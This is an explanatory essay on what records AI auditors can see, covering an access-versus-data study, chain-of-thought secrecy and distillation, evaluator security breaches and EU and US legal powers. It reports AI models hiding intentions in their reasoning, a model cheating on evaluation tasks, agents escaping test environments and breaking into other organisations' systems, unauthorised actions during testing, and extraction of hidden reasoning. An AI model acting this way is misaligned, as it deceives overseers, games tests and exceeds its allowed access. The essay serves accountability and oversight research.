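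The results form a surface. A level curve joins all the combinations of resources that give an equally good audit, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If one curve passes through both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", an auditor can substitute one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit. A company that refuses to share activations might agree to allow more queries, and a level curve shows how many more the auditor would need for an equally good audit.

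#### Estimating fairness

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on random synthetic data. Each classifier had five inputs, one of which marked the person's group, and gave a yes-or-no answer. A training setting pushed some towards large demographic parity gaps and others towards small ones. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries to a classifier, half from each group, to estimate its gap. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

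Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 parameters or more, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the final answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

The small effect of access is to be expected from the definition of the gap. The large effect of compute probably has more to do with the probe than with fairness audits. An auditor can estimate the gap by counting approvals and subtracting, which takes almost no computing power. The probe instead received inputs and distances between data points, a total of 5,450 numbers for 100 queries, and had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap from them. The smallest probes passed all those numbers through a single artificial neuron, so it's not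 surprising that larger ones did better.

#### Catching manipulated answers

A company under audit could cheat by answering a query with the model's response to some other input. To simulate this, the researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers of the same size. For each query, they chose a substitute input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence and was otherwise as similar to the real query as possible. They then tested how well the probe could distinguish these manipulated responses from honest ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

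When the probe saw only the final answers, it scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries and parameters it had. A bare yes or no reveals nothing about which input produced it unless the auditor already knows how the model would respond. On average, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may keep information that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes seldom helped.

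Access therefore mattered most in this task, but it didn't make detection reliable. Even with access to every hidden layer, the average score was only about 0.69, though that average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which did little better than guessing.

The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers swapped in the nearest input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. The classifiers were unsure about these inputs, and the numerical score alone was enough for almost perfect detection. A company might also cheat more cleverly than in the main experiment by inventing activations to fit the query instead of copying them from a real run, but the researchers did not test this.

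An auditor with the weights could do this task without a probe by running the query on their own copy and comparing the answers, provided they knew that the copy was the model under audit. The paper's scale of access stops at activations, so it leaves out access to the weights, which would help most.

#### Detecting lies

The lie-detection task used real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, all with public weights and 24 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, an existing dataset. In the main set, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model has been told to deceive and gives the wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question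 and the reply, but not the instruction, and was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations.

The table gives average scores for the largest probes. "Outputs" means the text of the reply and a summary of its probabilities, and "one layer" adds the hidden layer nearest the output.

| Model | Outputs, 100 conversations | Outputs, 3,000 conversations | One layer, 100 conversations | One layer, 3,000 conversations |
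|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 70B | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On Gemma, an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers does as well as one with 100 conversations and one layer. On Mistral, about 1,000 conversations are enough to match the layer, but on Qwen even 3,000 don't come close. A regulator who used the Gemma result to decide how many conversations could replace access to a layer on Qwen would accept a much worse audit.

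Each layer of access beyond the first available one added 0.01 or less on average. Compute mattered even less than access or data. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost all cases.

These scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new sets, the user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about, for example, biological weapons, and the model lies by choosing a different answer from the one it normally gives. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Without access to the hidden layers, they had scored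 slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.56.

More training data also often lowered scores on new kinds of lie. For probes with hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 conversations reduced the average score by 0.015 to 0.028, although it helped in some cases.

This is probably because the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the activations, rather than the lying itself. Llama's probe did best on a set in which instructions can also tell the model to lie, scoring 0.81. This is a serious problem for auditors, who would most like to catch lies that nobody requested. They are also unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of such lies, because labelling them would require already knowing that the model was lying.

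### How far the findings reach

The paper concludes that access can have diminishing returns and that auditors can sometimes make up for a lack of access with data or compute. Both conclusions fit its results, but the manipulation task contradicts the broader claim that one hidden layer is enough for any audit, which a company could easily draw from them. In that task, the layer furthest from the output added almost as much as the one nearest to it.

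Two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs and 56 hidden neurons. The paper doesn't show that the same pattern would appear in a language model with billions of parameters, or in an agent that works for hours with tools. The third task used large language models, but the questions were simple and the researchers had asked for most of the lies. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't represent all possible audits.

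The simulated auditors are also limited because a probe gets a fixed set of queries, whereas a good human or AI auditor chooses each question based on the last answer. The scores are therefore a minimum for each combination of resources, since a better method might do more with the same ones. The paper's contour charts, however, overstate what an auditor could achieve. They show the best of 64 runs, picked by its score on the test examples, and a real auditor wouldn't know which of 64 probes is the best.

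"Compute" in the paper means the size of the probe. It doesn't include the compute needed to run the model under audit, which is likely to be greater when an auditor runs an agent through thousands of long tasks. If a company offered free computing time in place of deeper access, the auditor couldn't use these results to decide whether to accept.

Drawing the level curves requires every level of access to the model and a set of examples with known answers. Outsiders can do this for open models, as Goyal and colleagues did, but for a closed model they would need the access they are trying to negotiate. They could use a curve from an open model instead, though the differences between Gemma and Qwen suggest this would be risky.

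The experiments also left out logs, training data and internal documents. The paper suggests that researchers could add these to the method, and for some questions they would probably help in the same way as the other resources. For example, an auditor who knows from the training data which topics a company tried to suppress could choose better prompts and so send fewer. But even full access to the model would not reveal the 31 answers that the invented company's staff threw out.

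## Why do companies withhold these records?

Companies withhold records to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, to keep dangerous findings from people who would misuse them, and to stop thieves and rivals from copying their models. They may also want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, though they have less reason to say so. Most of these are better reasons not to publish a record than to refuse to show it to an evaluator who has agreed to keep it secret.

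### Trade secrets and rivals

A rival could quickly use details such as a model's design, how staff trained it and when the next one will be ready. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators who work inside their offices could take such information to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make evaluation harder, because staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague and a ban would further divide a small pool of experts.

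Brundage and colleagues reply that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. In mergers, for example, a "clean team" can study confidential information because its members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. METR has similar rules. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its replies. It also warns staff not to confirm that METR has no access to a model, since this could reveal which companies it is working with.

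Some companies have accepted the risk of sharing secrets with outsiders. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some nonpublic information, so one organisation learned secrets from four competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. But those models were already public, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether the companies would trust each other with secrets.

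Even with a confidentiality agreement, the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge risk. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Training methods are a good example of information that both outside evaluators and competitors want. Companies often train a model by having a grader, usually another model, score its attempts at a task. If the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of its recent training, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.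 An evaluator who knew nothing about the graders could not tell how far to trust the model's reasoning, but details of how OpenAI's graders work would also interest its competitors.

Redactions can leave an evaluator's conclusions intact. In a comment on METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato listed the material METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of it affected the conclusions, but readers have to trust METR on this.

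### Hidden reasoning and copied models

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the original. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring as reasons for hiding it. OpenAI hoped to read the raw chain of thought for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to be free to write what it "thought", so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to see reasoning that might break them.

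Later research supported the part about monitoring. OpenAI found that models often state their intentions openly, for example by writing "Let's hack", but can learn to hide them if training penalises such thoughts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. If the reasoning is such good evidence of misbehaviour, outside evaluators need it too. The risk that models will learn to hide their intentions is a reason not to train on the reasoning, but evaluators can read it without training anything.

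OpenAI has since shown the raw chain of thought to some outside evaluators. METR used reasoning traces in its assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had run GPT-5.6 Sol with the raw chain of thought visible. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

The commercial reason for hiding reasoning from everyone else has grown stronger. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. Companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

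Raw reasoning is especially useful for distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first observed in July 2026, that got the company's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning. The operators obtained it through conversations with the models, not by breaking into a database. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI also trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries.

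Companies cite safety as well as profit as reasons for withholding these records. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a developer who copies a model's abilities may not build equally strong safeguards. It estimates that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

The risk of copying is not a strong reason to hide a model's reasoning from evaluators. The known copying campaigns worked through customer accounts and needed huge numbers of replies. An evaluator who read 5,000 transcripts would see about 0.03% as many exchanges as Anthropic counted in those campaigns, and a contract could forbid training on them. The evaluator would still have to store the transcripts securely, because a leak could help a rival, and exact reasoning is more useful to a rival than ordinary replies.

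Customers lose more from the secrecy. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison complained in 2024 that customers were paying for reasoning they could not see. O'Shei argues that businesses need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

### Theft from the evaluator

Even an honest evaluator can be hacked, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. In its account of them, it divides its data into four categories (METR, 2026). The least sensitive is published material, followed by unpublished results from public models. The third, sensitive data, includes outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, and the keys (passwords for software) that give access to them. The most sensitive category covers companies' training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

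In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, controlling them through an app the researcher had used AI to write. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the models' developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use models heavily and often produce errors, and because it could not set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker got any further.

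In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to advanced models. They tried stolen passwords, sent staff fraudulent messages and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public transcript viewer. A bug made unpublished results accessible, and the database also contained sensitive model data that staff had put there by mistake. METR took the viewer's query system offline when it learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the system in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or obtained any nonpublic data.

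These incidents give companies a real reason to worry. A few weeks before the first one, METR had publicly described its security measures, including limits on which devices could log in to most of its services. Those measures didn't cover the researcher's personal server. In March, METR's practice of keeping sensitive access separate limited the damage. In May that separation failed, and METR was lucky that the person who found the bug was honest. METR also holds keys to models that run without safeguards, and if the attacker had stolen one of those, three weeks of unnoticed use could have done far more harm.

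But the incidents do not justify refusing all access. METR's list of the data it handles does not mention model weights, which would be the most valuable thing to steal, and evaluators often do not need to keep copies of the records. METR has since moved its public services to a separate system and hired a head of security. Companies can also let evaluators examine sensitive material on company premises, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that its three reviewers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. Working on-site reduces the risk of theft but makes evaluators depend on the company for equipment and time.

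### Privacy and dangerous findings

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and they have not agreed to let an auditor read those conversations. Removing names may not be enough, because the details can identify the person. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes extract training data through an ordinary API, so even access to a model can expose private information.

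The privacy argument applies to users' conversations and some training data, but not to most evaluation records. No customer wrote the invented company's 1,000 test prompts, so the company could not cite privacy to justify hiding the 31 discarded answers. When a claim concerns real conversations, such as how often users ask about suicide, an evaluator could count the relevant conversations on the company's computers and take away only the totals. Courts have faced the same conflict when people suing AI companies demanded chat logs.

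Some test records are dangerous to publish. A company that published its full results would also publish any answer in which its model explained how to make a poison. Brundage and colleagues warn that in biosecurity even the test questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish. But an evaluator can read the answers and report how many were dangerous without publishing the instructions.

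Testing can also cause harm without a leak, because evaluators often use models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* traces the three incidents it disclosed in July to a setup mistake in a third party's test environment, which gave Anthropic's models internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Evaluators need to contain these models better, but companies run dangerous tests themselves, so keeping outsiders away would not remove the risk.

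### Liability and embarrassment

Little direct evidence supports the legal argument for secrecy, but the incentive is easy to see. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot encourages delusions and the company releases it anyway, a user who later sues could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Showing records to outsiders can also break the law. Export controls, for example, may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain technical information. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices and the protection does not create a gap in liability. Refusing an audit gives a company only limited protection, because a court may still order it to hand over its internal records.

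Fear of embarrassment is harder to document, because a company that hides something for this reason will usually give another. In 2024, OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought, and fear of embarrassment could have been part of the reason.

There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI approved a post in which METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. Because of the cheating, METR could not reliably estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect bad behaviour and was willing to report it.

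A company may gain credibility by revealing bad news. But METR pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on nonpublic information. Someone who sees only approved reports can't tell how often companies blocked others to avoid embarrassment.

### Should outsiders treat silence as bad news?

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Suppose three firms sell products of quality 1, 2 and 3. Buyers know the three qualities but not which firm has which, and they pay each firm a price equal to the quality they expect. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free.

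If all three stay silent, buyers pay each of them the average, 2. The best firm can get 3 by proving its quality, so it does. Buyers then know that the two silent firms have qualities 1 and 2, and pay them 1.5 each. The middle firm can now get 2 by proving its quality, so it does too. Buyers can then infer that the last silent firm has quality 1, and they pay it 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

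By this reasoning, a company that refuses to show its safety records probably has the worst ones. But the result depends on the conditions.

**Disclosure has to be cheap.** Suppose that proving quality costs 0.6. If all the firms start out silent, the best one still discloses, because 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 is more than the 2 it gets by staying silent. The middle firm would then get 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 by disclosing, which is less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent, so the unravelling stops and buyers can't tell the middle firm from the worst one. At a cost of 1.6, even the best firm would stay silent. For an AI company, disclosure also carries the risk that an evaluator leaks a training method or loses hidden reasoning to a hacker, so a fairly safe company might have good reason to refuse.

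Disclosure also depends on how buyers interpret silence. If they assume every silent firm is the worst and pay it 1, the middle firm will disclose at a cost of 0.6, because that leaves it with 1.4. Customers or regulators who are known to distrust silence can therefore increase disclosure. If disclosure costs more than 1, however, the middle firm will stay silent even when buyers assume the worst.

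Disclosure persuades buyers only if outsiders can verify it. If three firms with quality 1, 2 and 3 can only make claims, all of them will claim 3, and buyers will ignore the claims and pay for the average, 2. Similarly, outsiders need access to a company's records to verify its statement that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. Sometimes even the company can't prove that its model is safe, because good test results can have more than one explanation. METR said that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

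**Outsiders have to know that the firm has evidence.** Suppose each firm has only a 50% chance of having proof of its quality, and buyers can't tell whether it does. The best and middle firms disclose whenever they have proof. The silent firms are then the worst firm, which never discloses, and the better firms when they lack proof. The average quality of a silent firm is

(1 × 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 3) / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.75

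The worst firm therefore gets 1.75 instead of 1 by hiding its evidence. An AI company could likewise say that it never ran a test or has already deleted the logs. Requiring companies to keep certain records would make these excuses less believable.

A company's refusal to release logs does not prove that it is hiding wrongdoing. IBM at first withheld the logs from the Deep Blue match even though Kasparov's accusation was very probably false.

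The invented company would have a weaker excuse. It has already revealed that it ran the test by announcing the 98% figure, and it would risk very little by letting an evaluator read the 31 discarded answers in its office. If it refused, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the answers were bad. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw such conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. They would let an independent body settle disputes over whether a refusal was justified.

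## What can regulators demand to see?

Brundage and colleagues note that companies usually grant evaluators access through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. If a company refuses to show an evaluator a record, the evaluator can do little except report the refusal, whereas a regulator can fine the company. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand documents about the most capable AI models and test the models with access to their internals. Laws in California and New York instead make companies publish and report certain information, but don't give outsiders a right to inspect the records behind it.

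### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act calls large language models "general-purpose AI models" because people can use them for many tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

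These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, it has to wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The European Commission says it prefers to talk to companies first, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If that isn't enough, it can send a formal request for information. *Article 91*, as published by the Commission, lets it request the documentation a company has to keep about its models, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of the whole enforcement system.

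Suppose the act's strictest rules applied to the invented company, whose staff excluded 31 dangerous answers before announcing that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. The company would have to document its evaluation methods and results, and the Commission could request the excluded runs as additional information. If the company sent only the other 969 runs, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete response, even if the model turned out to be safe. If staff had deleted the 31 answers, the Commission could not obtain them and would have to run its own tests on the model.

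*Article 92*, also in the European Commission's published text, allows such tests when the company's answers were insufficient to assess its compliance. It also allows them when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it starts. It can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code".

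The article doesn't mention model weights, but the European Commission's rules for applying it do. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists weights, source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so that a company can't obstruct a test with tight usage limits. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding weights if it only wanted to repeat the 1,000 prompts.

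Under the same regulation, the Commission can make a company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning the evaluators' prompts and training the model to answer them well. It also removes a second record of the test, so the Commission will need a good log of its own if the company later disputes the result.

Articles 91 and 92 do not mention searches of a company's offices. When the Commission asks for documents, it largely relies on the company to find them. Even an honest company can miss some, as Anthropic did when it first reviewed its transcripts this summer. Access to the company's computers could let evaluators look for themselves, but the Commission would have to request it.

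Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently withholds information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies to breaches of the act's other rules, so a company could be fined as much for hiding evidence of a breach as for the breach itself.

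### Who examines the model, and who can read the results

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could count against some of the most experienced evaluators. METR, for example, has worked under agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

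The AI Office may need the help. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, fewer than a third of its employees worked on AI safety when a question arose about the EU's technical capacity to enforce the rules.

*Article 78*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. This weakens the argument that a company can't show its secrets to a regulator, but it also means the public may learn little from what the regulator sees.

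Companies don't have the final say over what is secret, though. In formal proceedings, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and describe each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission can assume that the document contains no secrets. The full regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also lets the Commission publish information over a company's objection if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough, after giving at least a week's notice.

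### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to test their riskiest models but doesn't require outside testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model as well as testing it themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one.

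The code also covers models already on the market. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. The company still chooses the evaluators, although it has to publish its selection criteria.

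Signing the code of practice is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory is obeying the law. A company can still use the code to show how it meets its duties, and the Commission considers commitments under it when setting a fine. If a signatory turns an evaluator away, the evaluator can complain to the AI Office but has no enforceable right under the code to access the model.

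### Logs from high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk unless someone builds it into such a system.

High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, the image or other input that led to a match, and who checked the result. Some guides blur this distinction; BAUER GROUP's compliance page *Record-Keeping*, for example,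 lists the biometric requirements as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

Companies that provide or use a high-risk system have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That could be too short. Anthropic found a January incident in its transcripts only in August, when a company keeping logs for the minimum period could already have lawfully deleted them. National authorities will be able to demand the logs if they give reasons. They will also be able to ask for source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

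None of these duties apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The legislators said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs too much. Until the duties apply, someone who suspects a hiring system treated them unfairly can't rely on the AI Act to ensure that a log exists.

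### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission publicly confirmed using its powers over general-purpose models about two months after they came into force. That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. On October 9, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models.

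Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient. A legal power is therefore useful even when companies cooperate, because it lets the regulator decide when it has seen enough.

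Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December but might slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. As of December 6 it had not announced a decision, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not publicly used its power to demand weights or employee-level access, and nobody knows how well that power will work if a company resists.

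The Commission can use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 before opening a formal investigation, so opening one would not by itself give it more access. It would be a step towards a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission would have to set out its preliminary findings, give the company at least 21 days to respond, and let the company see the evidence. In an emergency, the Commission can also order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before an investigation opens.

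### Does the AI Act cover tests that go wrong?

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2 of the act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both breaches happened during testing, and lawyers described in the press reports argue that the act therefore does not cover them. If they are right, a company might also refuse to hand over the logs of such a test, arguing that there is no compliance to check. But Article 91 also lets the Commission request information that the scientific panel needs for its work, which might give the Commission another way to get the logs.

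People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the act gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the research exemption covered everything that happens before release, the reference to development would have little effect.

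The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission would probably have a weak argument that this includes an agent accidentally escaping and breaking into a real company. The act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data, which describes a planned trial much better than an accidental escape.

The timing of each test could matter more. If a company tested a model it already sold in Europe, it would have difficulty claiming the exemption for tests done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could also look at the company's other models. If the company used the same test environments for a model already on sale, a failure in one of those environments would raise doubts about its risk assessment for that model. For an unreleased model, the exemption is a serious obstacle, and a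 court may have to decide what it covers.

This uncertainty leaves a gap in the EU's otherwise broad powers. Companies often test their most capable models for weeks or months before release, with the usual safeguards off. If the exemption covers all of this testing, the Commission could examine the released model in detail but have no clear right to the records of its most dangerous tests.

### A right for researchers

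Under the AI Act, outside experts can examine a model only if the Commission appoints them or the company agrees. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, gives researchers their own right of access. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

To get nonpublic data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.

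The platform then has 15 days to object. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept it. This process would suit many disputes over AI records. For example, a company worried about revealing its training methods could offer to let the researcher read transcripts on its premises.

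Article 40 also gives qualifying researchers access to data that is already public on a platform, without prior approval from the national regulator. In December 2025, the Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One was a breach of this rule, because X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with automated tools, and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way.

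The X case shows that the EU is willing to punish a company for obstructing researchers, but the fine came almost two years after the investigation opened. An AI company might replace a model several times in that period. The case also concerned public posts. Researchers could not use their right to nonpublic data until late October 2025, after the Commission had written the detailed rules, so the case is little evidence of how platforms will respond to more sensitive requests.

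Experts under the AI Act work on the Commission's questions and must keep the company's secrets, whereas researchers under Article 40 choose their own topic, within the law's limits, and must commit to making their results public for free. These researchers might be able to study a chatbot built into a large platform, such as Grok on X, but Article 40 would not help them get the evaluation record of a model sold through an API.

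### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its most extensive requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

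Some information goes only to the state. About every three months, the largest developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years, which could help an investigator later. However, the duty to keep originals covers only the unredacted text of the published documents, so a company that had published only the 98% figure might not have to keep the 1,000 transcripts behind it.

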